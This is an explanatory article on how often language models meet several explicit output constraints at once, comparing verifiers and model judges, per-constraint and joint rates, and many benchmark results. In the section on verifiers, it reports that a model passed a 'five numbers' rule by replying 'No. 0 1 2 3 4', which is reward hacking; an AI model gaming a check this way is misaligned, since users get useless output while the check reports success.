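# How reliably language models satisfy several explicit output constraints at once, and whether revision removes the violations

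## What is an explicit output constraint, and when does a response comply?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request, or prompt. An explicit constraint is a stated requirement on the model's output or actions that a response either meets or breaks. For example, users often want an answer in a certain format or under a certain length. Many models can also call outside functions, known as tools, and users limit which tools the model may call and how often. Constraints matter most where software passes the model's output straight to other software without anyone reading it.

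A company might use a model to summarise support tickets, with a prompt that sets six rules for each ticket. The model must answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read. It must stay within 80 words and include the ticket number. It may use only two tools, `search_tickets` and `read_ticket`, and make at most four calls. It must search before it reads anything.

The summary is the task, not one of the six constraints. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) separates the request, which specifies the task, from the constraints, which set conditions on the response. A model can do the task well while violating the constraints, or satisfy the constraints while doing the task badly.

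### Stated rules, unstated expectations and matters of taste

The ticket prompt leaves out a lot. For example, it does not forbid the model to copy a customer's card number into the summary, though the company would surely object to that. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) deals with such requirements, which users expect but never state. In one example, a user says "Turn on Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment but may still want emergency contacts to get through.

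Developers often leave such gaps. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a trip adviser whose prompt specifies the task and tone but omits visa requirements and weather warnings. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, models from 2024 and early 2025, and found that accuracy on a requirement was 22.6% lower on average when the prompt left it out. Still, the models met 41.1% of the unstated requirements almost every time. An unstated expectation can matter a great deal, and researchers can measure whether a model meets it, but a model that misses it has not violated an explicit constraint. If the company adds "leave out card numbers" to the prompt, that instruction is an explicit constraint.

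Matters of taste fail the definition for a different reason: the author states them, but no clear line separates meeting them from breaking them. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, give "write with a funny tone" as an example. Their benchmark, IFEval, avoids the problem by using only what they call verifiable instructions, such as "write in more than 400 words". Less obvious cases turn up too. A demand for the "most up-to-date" information sounds factual, yet nobody can check it unless the prompt fixes a date or a source, as Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*

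An author can often turn a preference into a constraint by choosing a standard, as when "keep it short" becomes "at most 80 words". Someone must still decide, before the checking starts, whether JSON field names count as words and whether a call that returns an error uses up one of the four. Otherwise, two honest checkers will disagree about the same response.

Some constraints fall between stated and unstated. *AGENTIF* (2025) distinguishes constraints that always apply from those that apply only under a condition ("flag the response if it contains sensitive content"), and both of these are explicit. Its remaining type is harder to classify because the prompt includes a few sample answers in JSON but no instruction that the next answer must be in JSON.

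### The main kinds of constraint

The six rules of the ticket example each stand for a common kind.

| Kind | Rule in the ticket example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Answer in JSON | Whether a JSON parser accepts the text |
| Length | At most 80 words | A word count |
| Required or forbidden content | Include the ticket number | A text search for the number |
| Order of steps | Search before any read | The sequence of calls in the log |
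| Access | Use only the two named tools | The tool names in the log |
| Resource | At most four calls | The number of calls in the log |

The first three rows cover constraints on the written answer. *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides these in nearly the same way and adds a category for language constraints, such as a rule that the answer be in Chinese.

The other kinds matter mainly when a model uses tools. An access constraint limits which tools, parameters or data a model may use, or sets what it must do before using them. A resource constraint is a rate limit or a cap on rounds of interaction, tool calls, tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) or cost. The kinds overlap. "Search before any read" is a rule about order, but it is also an access constraint because it sets a condition on using `read_ticket`. Other rules about order don't concern access.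 For example, one of IFEval's 25 instruction types requires the model to repeat the request word for word before answering it.

### Who checks, and how well

A verifier is a program that checks by fixed rules whether a response meets a constraint. A verifier can check all six ticket rules if it has the log of tool calls as well as the answer, because the finished summary doesn't show whether a read happened too early. Running a verifier takes little compute, and it returns the same verdict every time it checks the same response.

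A verifier can still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe a prompt that requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, a simple text match can fail because of the added asterisks, and the verifier rejects an email that most people would accept. The benchmark therefore has a second, looser score, which repeats each check after removing such marks or the first or last line. This can cause the opposite error, since an answer over the word limit may pass once a line is removed. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies, mostly on mathematics and code, and find that rule-based answer checkers err mainly by rejecting correct answers in unexpected forms. The ticket company's verifier would probably make this mistake when valid JSON appears inside code block marks. It should ignore those marks only if the company's own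 software does.

The larger limit is that a verifier checks only its own rule. Yoon and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Pro, when required to include exactly five numbers in its answer, replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Three language models rated the quality of that reply at 2.00 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the rule. In the ticket example, a JSON object with the ticket number but no summary would satisfy every written rule.

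Some requirements can't be checked by a fixed rule, such as whether the summary names the customer's main complaint. For these, researchers use a model judge, which is a language model that reads the requirement and the response and decides whether the response complies. Some benchmarks use both code and a model judge. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses code to check formatting, vocabulary and syntax, and a model judge to check meaning and business or legal rules. The judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.82, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.94.

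Stronger judges do better. In June 2026 Peng and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 2,458 individual requirements that people had already labelled. They used balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on met and unmet requirements, so guessing scores 50%. The best score was 94.7% on research reports (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 89.4% on the records of coding agents (GPT-5.4). Human annotators reached 94.5% and 90.5% against the same final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as a careful person. On the coding records, the judges as a group had the most trouble with requirements about tool use and project rules, which code can often check from the log.

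Disputed cases are much harder to judge. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected requirements on which four judges kept disagreeing. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, scored 56.0% on these, not far above guessing. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but that figure is probably too high because o3 was one of the two models whose shared verdicts were used as the correct labels.

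Small error rates compound when a response has to pass several checks. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the constraints that a response meets, and its errors are independent. A response that meets all six constraints then passes all six checks only 74% of the time (0.95 to the sixth power). This is a good reason to use a verifier for every constraint it can check.

### Two ways to count

Once each check has a result, there are two natural ways to sum up. The per-constraint rate is the share of individual constraints that responses meet. The joint compliance rate is the share of responses that meet every one of their constraints. Suppose a model makes *n* attempts with *K* constraints each, and let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 if it does not. Then

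$$\text{per-constraint rate} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K} c_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{joint compliance rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{K} c_{ij}$$

The product in the second formula is 1 only if every factor is 1, so an attempt that breaks even one constraint scores 0.

Suppose the company runs the model on ten tickets and checks each attempt against six constraints, and 57 of the 60 checks pass. The per-constraint rate is 57/60, or 95%. Joint compliance is 70% if the three failures are in different attempts, because seven attempts then satisfy all six constraints. It is 90% if all three are in the same attempt.

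With *K* constraints and a per-constraint rate of *P*, the joint rate is at most *P* and at least 1 − *K*(1 − *P*). It equals the lower limit when no attempt fails more than one constraint. This limit falls as *K* grows, so a high per-constraint rate guarantees less about the joint rate when there are more constraints.

Models differ widely in how much their failures concentrate in the same responses. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve constraints at a time and checked the responses with verifiers. Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of individual constraints but satisfied every constraint in only 12.4% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro met slightly fewer, 42.1%, but satisfied every constraint in 39.4% of its responses. Part of this difference may come from the set-up, because Gemini put its answer inside the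 requested tags only 47% of the time. Without tags, the verifiers scored the full text, which could make many constraints fail at once.

The two rates have several names. Zhou and colleagues call them instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, as does *When Instructions Multiply* (2025). Vasileva calls them marginal and strict satisfaction rates, and Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) call them Acc and Pass in *RefineBench*. When prompts have different numbers of constraints, the first rate also depends on how it is averaged. IFEval pools all the checks, which gives more weight to prompts with more constraints, whereas *RefineBench* computes the share of checks passed for each response.

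The joint rate is usually more useful when a program consumes the output. If the ticket summary is not valid JSON, the company's database cannot load it, even if its length is correct. If the JSON is valid but lacks the ticket number, the database cannot file it. The per-constraint rate is more useful when a developer wants to know which rule to work on, or when an employee edits every summary anyway and each broken rule takes only a little time to fix.

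### Compliance at every step, and compliance after repair

Suppose the model calls `read_ticket` first. The system rejects the call and explains why, and the model then searches, reads the ticket and delivers a perfect summary. This attempt fails under strict compliance, which requires the model to meet every constraint with no violation at any step, but passes under compliance after repair, which is judged by the final state. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a separate score for each in *CCTU*, a benchmark of tool use under constraints.

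For the written answer, the difference is often slight. If the model cuts a 95-word draft to 78 words before anyone uses it, the company has lost only some time and a little money. The difference matters more for actions. If the system had let the early read through, the model would have seen data it was not yet allowed to see, and no later revision could have undone that. Nor can revision recover what was spent on a fifth tool call. If the rejected read counts towards the limit of four calls, repairs can also use up that limit.

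In IFEval, "strict" means that the verifier checks the text without cleaning it up first, while in Vasileva's paper it means that a response satisfies all constraints at once. Neither use refers to repair.

### How much help a model gets when it revises

Self-refinement is a model's revision of its own earlier output, with or without outside feedback. (Lee and colleagues keep the term for revision without guidance.) Results depend heavily on how much the model learns about its mistakes. Say that a summary of ticket 4817 runs to 93 words and omits the ticket number. The company could respond in four ways:

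- It gives no help and simply asks the model to check and improve its answer.
- It repeats the list of all six requirements, without saying which ones failed.
- It lists the failed requirements: the length limit and the ticket number.
- It gives exact feedback: the summary has 93 words against a limit of 80, so at least 13 must go; the number 4817 is missing; there are no other violations.

Revision is unaided when the model has no outside information about what is wrong. It is still unaided if the model is given again a list of requirements that were in the prompt from the start. Revision becomes guided once the model is told which requirements it failed.

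*RefineBench* shows how far apart these levels can be. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro fully satisfied the checklist on 31.3% of problems after five rounds without help, on 75.8% when it could see the whole checklist, and on 94.7% when it saw the items it had failed. The 75.8% figure does not apply directly to explicit constraints, because the original prompts in *RefineBench* do not state the checklist. Seeing the checklist therefore gives the model new information, whereas the ticket model had its six rules from the start.

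Exact feedback is a verifier's correct report of all remaining violations. A model judge may miss a violation or report a false one, and if the revision then goes wrong, either the judge or the model under test could be at fault. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, remove this doubt by using the same fixed rules to write the feedback and to decide final success. For a length rule, their verifier reports the current word count, the target, and how many words to add or delete. The correction rate, the share of violations that a model repairs after feedback, then measures the model's ability to act on a correct report.

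## How often do models meet every constraint in a written answer, and which kinds fail?

After 2023, IFEval became the standard measure of how well models follow constraints in answers written without tools. It has 541 prompts, and code gives each answer a strict and a loose score. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* reports that the prompts average only 1.54 constraints each, which makes them easy in that respect.

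IFEval no longer separates good models from very good ones. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading models as nearly perfect on it, and *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) notes scores above 80% even for some models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. IFEval also has too few prompts to rank the top models reliably. A score of 90% on its 541 prompts has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, so 92% is not clearly better. Training may also have raised the scores, because developers use the same kind of check as a reward, as *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) points out.

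IFBench, published in 2025, tests whether models can also follow less familiar rules. Its 300 prompts use 58 constraint types that IFEval lacks, and its designers kept the training types separate from the test types. One rule, for example, requires the last word of each sentence to become the first word of the next. Xu and colleagues ran IFBench on seven open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with thinking mode off. When code checked the answers as written, the share that met every constraint ranged from 28.3% for Qwen3.5 4B to 51.0% for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma met only slightly more of the individual constraints, 54.9%, because most prompts carry just one or two.

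Some of these failures come only from stray marks or extra lines. Under loose scoring, which does not count these as violations, the share of answers that meet every constraint rises from 37.0% to 43.0% for Gemma 4 12B, but only from 44.0% to 44.7% for Qwen3.5 27B. The gap between the two models narrows from 7 points to 1.7.

### Joint rates on harder tests

MulDimIF, one of several harder tests, gives each prompt one to eight constraints from up to four categories (content, format, language and length). Code checks the answers to its 1,200 test prompts.

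IFHierBench nests the constraints instead. A prompt may ask for a JSON object with a field that holds a list of three items, each at most 15 words long. The benchmark has 600 prompts, 150 at each of four depths, from constraints on the whole answer to constraints nested three levels down. Its 35 constraint types cover structure and content. Each prompt has its own program that finds the relevant part of the answer and checks it.

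ComplexIF places the constraints in a conversation. In its first part, which has 1,245 tasks, a user introduces one to three IFBench constraints over four to ten messages. The model's final answer must satisfy all of them, and code checks whether it does. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 could satisfy every constraint in at least one of eight attempts, so almost every task is known to be solvable. The second part has 1,471 tasks with a median of six requirements each, mostly about things like tone, persona or scope. Code checks about a fifth of these requirements. Three model judges grade the rest, and the score is the average of the three results.

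*EIFBENCH* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the most constraints per prompt. Each of its 1,000 prompts, mostly in Chinese, combines about eight tasks with 74 constraints in all, covering content, situation, style and format. The benchmark uses GPT-4o to check whether each constraint is met.

The table shows joint rates only. The median is the middle score among the models tested.

| Test | Models tested | Best joint rate | Median joint rate |
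|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, run by Xu and colleagues | 7 open-weight models, 2026 | 51.0% (Gemma 4 31B) | 37.0% |
| MulDimIF | 18 models, up to spring 2025 | 67.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 60.5% |
| IFHierBench | 7 models, 2025 and 2026 | 53.7% (GPT-5.5) | 19.8% |
| ComplexIF, checked by code | 14 models, 2025 and 2026 | 48.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 24.6% |
| ComplexIF, mostly judged | the same 14 models | 76.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 63.9% |
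| EIFBENCH, two-person dialogues | 18 models, up to spring 2025 | 0.4% (Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) | 0% |

The MulDimIF figures are the overall scores Ye and colleagues report. They look like joint rates, because they are lower than nearly all of the same models' scores for single categories.

The older models on MulDimIF score higher than most of the newer models on other tests because MulDimIF's constraints are easier, so the table does not show progress over time. With thinking mode off in both tests, Qwen3 32B satisfied every constraint on 58.9% of MulDimIF prompts and on 11.9% of the code-checked ComplexIF tasks.

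Newer models usually do better on the same test. On ComplexIF, Qwen3 32B, from 2025, came last of 14 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, met every constraint four times as often. The MulDimIF and EIFBENCH scores are therefore an outdated guide to what current models can do. Even ComplexIF, published in November 2026, covers Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rather than the newest models from Google and Anthropic.

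Some of the gap between models also comes from their settings. On ComplexIF, the proprietary models ran with thinking mode on, and most of the open-weight ones ran with it off. When Xu and colleagues turned thinking mode on for Qwen3.5 27B, its joint rate rose from 22.3% to 37.6%, above the 31.5% of Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version does not always score much higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 26.2%, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5.

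### What the lowest scores measure

The best result on EIFBENCH amounts to two fully compliant answers out of 450. The same models did much better when scored on individual constraints or single tasks. DeepSeek-R1 met 79.1% of individual constraints in the two-person dialogues, and all the constraints of a task 34.9% of the time. With about 74 constraints in a prompt, even a model that meets most of them will violate several in almost every answer.

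Judge error is a problem here too. Zou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of three people and found agreement of about 0.74, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable for a single verdict, but errors compound over 74 checks. If the judge wrongly rejected a random 1% of the constraints that an answer meets, a flawless answer would pass less than half the time. The joint rate on EIFBENCH is surely very low, but the 0.4% figure is imprecise.

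On IFHierBench, scores fall steeply when rules apply to parts of an answer. GPT-5.5 satisfied every constraint on 86.7% of prompts with no nesting, 49.3% with one level and 35.3% with three. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 78.7% to 22.7%, and no other model scored above 6.0% at the deepest level. Goldstein and colleagues also find that leading models struggle with the harder prompts in their test, which asks for documents with separate rules for particular sections.

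The deepest prompts must also carry several times as many constraints as the flat ones, because the averages that Mao and Chen report would otherwise be inconsistent. The fall from 86.7% to 35.3% therefore overstates the effect of nesting alone, since a model would probably lose many of those points on a long flat list too.

ComplexIF shows how much the kind of rule matters. On average, the models met 37.5% of the code-checked constraints and 90.6% of the requirements in the second part. Some of the code-checked constraints are very odd, such as one that asks for a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models failed this in all 369 attempts, and the two Gemini models succeeded in 6 of 62. But removing these tasks raises the joint rates by at most one point, so they do not explain the low scores.

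### Success once and success every time

These tests score one answer to each prompt. A company that summarises thousands of tickets also needs to know whether a model that complies once will comply again, both with the same prompt and with a slightly reworded one.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues measured this kind of consistency in *Humanity's First Exam* in November 2026. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeat and every variant in a group, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Another model scored 18.6% on this stricter measure, although it nearly always found the right answer at least once.

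Part of such a drop is arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try will succeed four times in a row only 89% of the time. For an automated process, 89% is still the relevant figure, because the process fails if any one answer fails.

Only 52 of the exam's 544 prompts, in 13 groups, test whether a model can follow strict prohibitions or formatting instructions that go against its usual way of answering, so 85.8% is not a compliance rate. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The questions are also harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries.

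IFEval++, a 2026 test that alters the wording of IFEval prompts, provides more direct evidence. Xu and colleagues summarise the test as showing that models lose accuracy on the altered prompts, some more than others. A high score on the original prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on reworded ones.

### Length is often the weakest category

MulDimIF gives a fairly clean comparison of categories because code checks all of them. On average, the 18 models met 86% of content constraints, 77% of format constraints, 76% of language constraints and 68% of length constraints. Length was the worst category for 13 of the models. Most content constraints are simple, such as including a keyword or ending with a full stop.

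Language was the worst category for four of the others. It covers letter case as well as the choice of language, so it includes rules such as starting every word with a capital letter. GPT-3.5 Turbo met only 43.0% of these constraints and Claude 3.5 Haiku 49.1%, but Qwen3 14B met 92.5% with thinking mode on. The weakness seems specific to particular models, and newer ones may not have it. Length was a more persistent problem, and even the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met only 76.2% of the length constraints.

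IFHierBench reports a similar pattern. Across its seven models, the per-constraint pass rate was lowest for the number of characters (53.5%), followed by the number of words (67.3%), the first word of a given paragraph (73.2%), choosing a value from a fixed list (75.6%) and the number of sentences (81.4%). Mao and Chen describe the length rules as exact counts, but they define the character rule as a range, and their word and sentence rules can set a minimum or a maximum.

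Stronger models have largely closed this gap. GPT-5.5 met 90.1% of the character rules and 96.7% of the word rules, while DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, met 28.5% and 37.0%. Of the five types, GPT-5.5 did worst on choosing from a fixed list, at 82.4%.

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, however, reports that models almost always met a lenient limit on sentence length. Its benchmark, MOSAIC, has 4,000 prompts for business texts such as marketing emails, with 1 to 20 constraints drawn from a pool of 21. In November 2025, all seven models tested met the rule "individual sentences should not exceed 25 words" more than 99% of the time. A model rarely needs to count to keep most sentences under 25 words, and an answer passes if at least half of its sentences are short enough. A limit on the whole answer, such as the 80-word maximum in the ticket example, is a different kind of constraint.

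### Why format can rank first or last

The difficulty of format constraints relative to other kinds varies by benchmark. They were the easiest of seven families on ComplexIF, with a per-constraint rate of 53.1%, but the hardest category on MOSAIC for five of the seven models.

The MOSAIC average includes two constraints with very different results. All seven models met the rule to answer in JSON at least 97% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B met the rule to arrange the text as lists with dashes 99% of the time, compared with 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 34% for Qwen3 8B and 7% for DeepSeek-R1 8B. The verifier passes an answer if at least half of its lines start with a dash, so a heading or a greeting lowers that share. Models that habitually use other bullet marks would also fail.

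The JSON result may be too favourable. MOSAIC gives partial credit to text that does not parse, with more credit when the syntax errors are small, and counts any score of 0.5 or more as a pass. An answer with a missing bracket could therefore pass, although the ticket company's database would reject it. MOSAIC also does not report how often a response meets every constraint. Its "prompt-level accuracy" is the average share of constraints met per response.

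On IFHierBench, format errors cause more failures than the ranking of constraint types suggests. Gemini 3 Flash met 77.8% of the character rules, its worst result among the five hardest types, yet it met only 24.1% of all constraints. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the rates by type exclude rules inside sections that the verifier could not find. If so, the model lost most of its points from missing or unreadable structure and relatively few from miscounting.

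The same model's joint rate was 33.2%, higher than its per-constraint rate. This is possible because prompts differ in their number of constraints. If a model fails at the outer level of a prompt with many nested rules, every nested rule counts as a failure in the per-constraint rate, but the whole prompt counts as only one failure in the joint rate.

Some of these structural failures may be harmless. In Mao and Chen's worked example, the verifier passes the whole response to a JSON parser, so it would reject correct JSON inside code block marks. A looser second score, like IFEval's, would show how many failures are of this kind.

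### Easy words, hard words and judged requirements

Rules about words show even more clearly that a category's name is a poor guide to its difficulty. On MOSAIC, the models included the required keywords 88% to 99% of the time. On ComplexIF, the per-constraint rate for the "words" family was 33.4%. That family includes the rule about linking each sentence to the next, which Claude Opus 4.6 broke in one poem by ending a sentence with "sea" and starting the next with "Sea-light". A model can satisfy a keyword rule with one word anywhere in the text, but it fails the linking rule if it misses a single link.

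The other hard families on ComplexIF make similar demands. Compliance rates were 19.7% for rules about sentences and 23.6% for rules about repetition, compared with 41.4% for counts and 51.7% for ratios. MOSAIC's readability rule is comparable. It requires a score between 70 and 80 on a formula based on word and sentence length, which depends on the whole text and which writers do not normally track. The seven models met it between 42% and 81% of the time.

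Requirements about meaning appear to be the easiest to meet. On MOSAIC, for example, most models scored close to 100% for a clear purpose and a consistent tone. These rates depend on a lenient threshold. GPT-4o mini rated each answer out of 10, and a 5, which meant "neutral", counted as a pass.

ComplexIF used yes-or-no questions and still found 90.6% compliance, so the pattern is probably real, though its size is less certain. Two judges agreed on 93% to 95% of the requirements, but much of that agreement would happen by chance because most answers pass under any judge. Changing the judge shifted a model's joint rate by up to 8.7 points but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

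### Do the models or the tests explain the differences?

Both matter, but the way a test is built explains more of the disagreement between rankings. Within ComplexIF, the 14 models did worst on much the same families. The typical correlation between two models' rankings of the families was 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. The dash rule on MOSAIC and the letter-case rules on MulDimIF are exceptions, where one model nearly always complies and another usually fails.

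Test designers also choose which constraints to include, and some deliberately look for failures. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2026) selected constraints for *CCR-Bench* that are common in practice but that models often break, such as word limits. Xu and colleagues limited how often any constraint type could appear, which removed many format tasks from ComplexIF. They also found that tasks built with Claude Opus 4.6 were easier for almost all models than those built with GPT-5.4, by as much as 12 points. An average over such a set measures performance on that mixture of constraints, which may be far from the mixture in a company's own prompts.

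How the prompt presents the constraints also affects how often models meet all of them. On MulDimIF, models met every constraint in an average of 63% of answers when the prompt included three worked examples with the same kinds of constraint, 57% when it listed the constraints one by one, and 52% when it included them in the wording of the request.

How much of the text a rule governs, and how precisely, is a more useful guide than the category names. Models usually follow a rule they can satisfy in one place, such as including the ticket number. They fail more often when they must keep a running count, hit a narrow range or make every sentence comply. In the ticket example, the 80-word limit is therefore the written rule models are most likely to break, particularly older or smaller models.

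## Why does joint compliance fall as constraints are added?

A response complies only if it breaks none of its constraints, so every added constraint gives the model another chance to fail. Suppose a model meets each of $k$ constraints with probability $p$, and meeting one has no bearing on meeting another. The probability that it meets all of them is then

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ met}) = p^k$$

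At 95% per constraint, for example, the joint rate for ten constraints is about 60%.

| Rate per constraint | 3 constraints | 6 constraints | 10 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |

If the rates differ, the joint rate is their product. Suppose the model in the ticket example follows five of the six rules 99% of the time and the 80-word limit 80% of the time. Its joint rate is 76%, and no improvement on the other five rules could raise it above 80%. Adding a rule that the model nearly always follows lowers the joint rate only slightly, so a model can follow all of ten easy rules more often than all of two easy rules and a hard one.

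### What the product rule leaves out

The rule assumes that failures are independent. If they cluster in the same responses, the joint rate is higher than the product. Suppose a model meets 95% of individual constraints, with ten in each prompt. If all its failures come from the 5% of responses that are empty, the joint rate is 95%, not the 60% given by the rule.

The joint rate can also be lower than the product, because following one rule may make another harder to follow. *VCIFBench* (2026), which tests this kind of interaction with questions about videos, reports that a required persona or tone can lead a model to add greetings and labels that break exact rules about form. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines one constraint as interfering with another if responses that meet the first are less likely than usual to meet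 the second, and as enhancing it if they are more likely to. This definition describes association, not cause, so in results pooled over many prompts, two unrelated rules will seem to enhance each other simply because some prompts are easier than others.

The rule also treats $p$ as fixed, though a model may satisfy the same constraint less often when it has nine others. If $p$ falls from 95% with one constraint to 90% with ten, the joint rate at ten is 35% instead of 60%. Researchers need the per-constraint rate at each number of constraints, as well as the joint rate, to tell these effects apart.

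### Rates measured alone are too high

*When Instructions Multiply* reports both rates on two test sets, using code to check compliance. ManyIFEval adds one to ten constraints to each of 216 writing tasks from IFEval, drawing on 15 types of constraint that can be combined. StyleMBPP adds one to six coding-style rules to each of 500 short Python problems. The task stays the same as the number of constraints grows, so harder tasks cannot explain the decline.

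The researchers tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows some of the ManyIFEval results. The third column is the result of applying the product rule to the per-constraint rate in the second.

| Model | Per-constraint rate, 1 constraint | Per-constraint rate, 10 constraints | That rate to the tenth power | Measured joint rate, 10 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 98% | 82% | 78% |
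| o3-mini, low effort | 97% | 94% | 54% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 55% | 0.3% | 0% |

Small differences in reliability on each constraint become large when the success rates for ten constraints are multiplied together. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini's success rate on individual constraints rose by only four percentage points, but the rate at which it met all of them at once rose by 25 points.

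*When Instructions Multiply* also tests the product rule using a separate rate for each model and type of constraint. When those rates were measured with each constraint given alone, the predicted joint rate at ten constraints was off by an average of 34 points across six models. Measuring them alongside nine other constraints reduced the average error to 2 points. So most of the error came from the fall in $p$, and once the researchers allowed for that, failures were close to independent.

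That second result is a little less impressive than it looks. Half of the six models had joint rates of 4% or less at ten constraints, and it is easy to be within 2 points of a number near zero. The estimate also requires running the model on prompts with ten constraints first, so it isn't a forecast.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts joint compliance from the number of constraints alone. Its predictions for new combinations of constraints were off by about 6 points on average. It worked less well when extrapolating to prompts with more constraints. When fitted on prompts with up to five constraints, it missed the rate at ten by 15 points on average, compared with 3 points when fitted on up to nine. A company that plans to use ten constraints would therefore get a better estimate by testing with about ten.

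Using a model as the judge would have hidden much of the decline. The joint rate measured with the verifiers fell from 57.4% at five constraints to 21.3% at ten, but when GPT-4o replaced them, it fell only from 81.5% to 65.7%.

Joint compliance also falls steeply on coding benchmarks. In *SWE-IF* (2025), most of the leading models scored below 50% on tasks with three or more instructions. The paper attributes this to multiplying the success rates for individual instructions, but a model that met each of three instructions 85% of the time would still meet all three 61% of the time. Multiplication alone would bring the rate for three instructions below 50% only if the model met each one less than 80% of the time.

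### A rule that fails only in company

One of the StyleMBPP rules limits every line of code to 79 characters. When this was the only rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. When the other five rules were added, Gemini followed it 20% of the time and Claude 2%.

This one rule accounts for most of the fall in Claude's joint compliance. With all six rules, Claude still met 80% of the individual constraints, which implies about 96% on the other five. If all six had been equally hard, the joint rate would have been 26%. It was actually 1%, because nearly every response broke this same rule.

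A likely cause is the rule that the file must include the MIT License notice, which has long paragraphs. A model that pastes each paragraph as a single line breaks the 79-character limit, even if its own code stays within it. Claude's scores fit a clash between two particular rules. If the test set uses all combinations equally often, the share of prompts that lack at least one of two given rules is 93% with two rules, 80% with three, 60% with four, 33% with five and 0% with all six. Claude's joint rates were 84%, 67%, 48%, 29% and 1%, a little below these shares up to five rules and almost zero with all six. The published results are for single rules, not pairs, so it is still a guess that the licence notice is responsible.

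The two rules are compatible because a model can break the notice into shorter lines. GPT-4o satisfied all six rules 68% of the time, even though it did worse than Claude when the line limit was the only rule (87%). A developer who sees a sharp drop like this can find the cause by removing the other rules one at a time, and then perhaps tell the model to wrap the notice.

### Up to twelve constraints at a time

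The largest test of this kind that relies only on verifiers is Constraint Saturation Evaluation, which Vasileva published in August 2026. Each of its 4,527 prompts contains between one and twelve constraints, drawn from 36 types. In one prompt, the task is to write a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e" or any word longer than eight letters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Fifteen models answered the prompts, and code ran 369,753 checks on their answers.

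A program rejected combinations that were impossible to satisfy, such as a ban on a letter that a required word contains. The parameters stayed in the same ranges, so word-count targets were no stricter in prompts with twelve constraints than in prompts with one. The order of the constraints was random and made almost no difference.

Averaged over the 15 models, the per-constraint rate closely followed

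$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added constraint lowered the rate at which models met individual constraints to about 92% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted a curve to this decline using prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The rate at which models met all constraints at once fell much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve. Models still met 40.7% of individual constraints when given eight and 29.2% when given twelve.

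GPT-5.5's joint rate first fell below half at seven constraints, Claude Opus 4.7's at six, Gemini 3.1 Pro's at four, and the other 12 models' at three or fewer. Vasileva's conclusion that instruction following stops being reliable beyond five or six constraints therefore fits only the best two models, and even they were hardly reliable at that point, since they failed almost half the time. Even GPT-5.5, which met 98.4% of constraints given one at a time, met only 80.2% when given eight at once and 53.0% when given twelve.

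Other tests give different results on whether the per-constraint rate falls. On ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues found no decline. The average joint rate fell from 33.4% on tasks with one constraint to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, but the per-constraint rate stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%. Three constraints may be too few to show a fall. ComplexIF's filter for solvable tasks probably also removes more of the awkward combinations as constraints are added.

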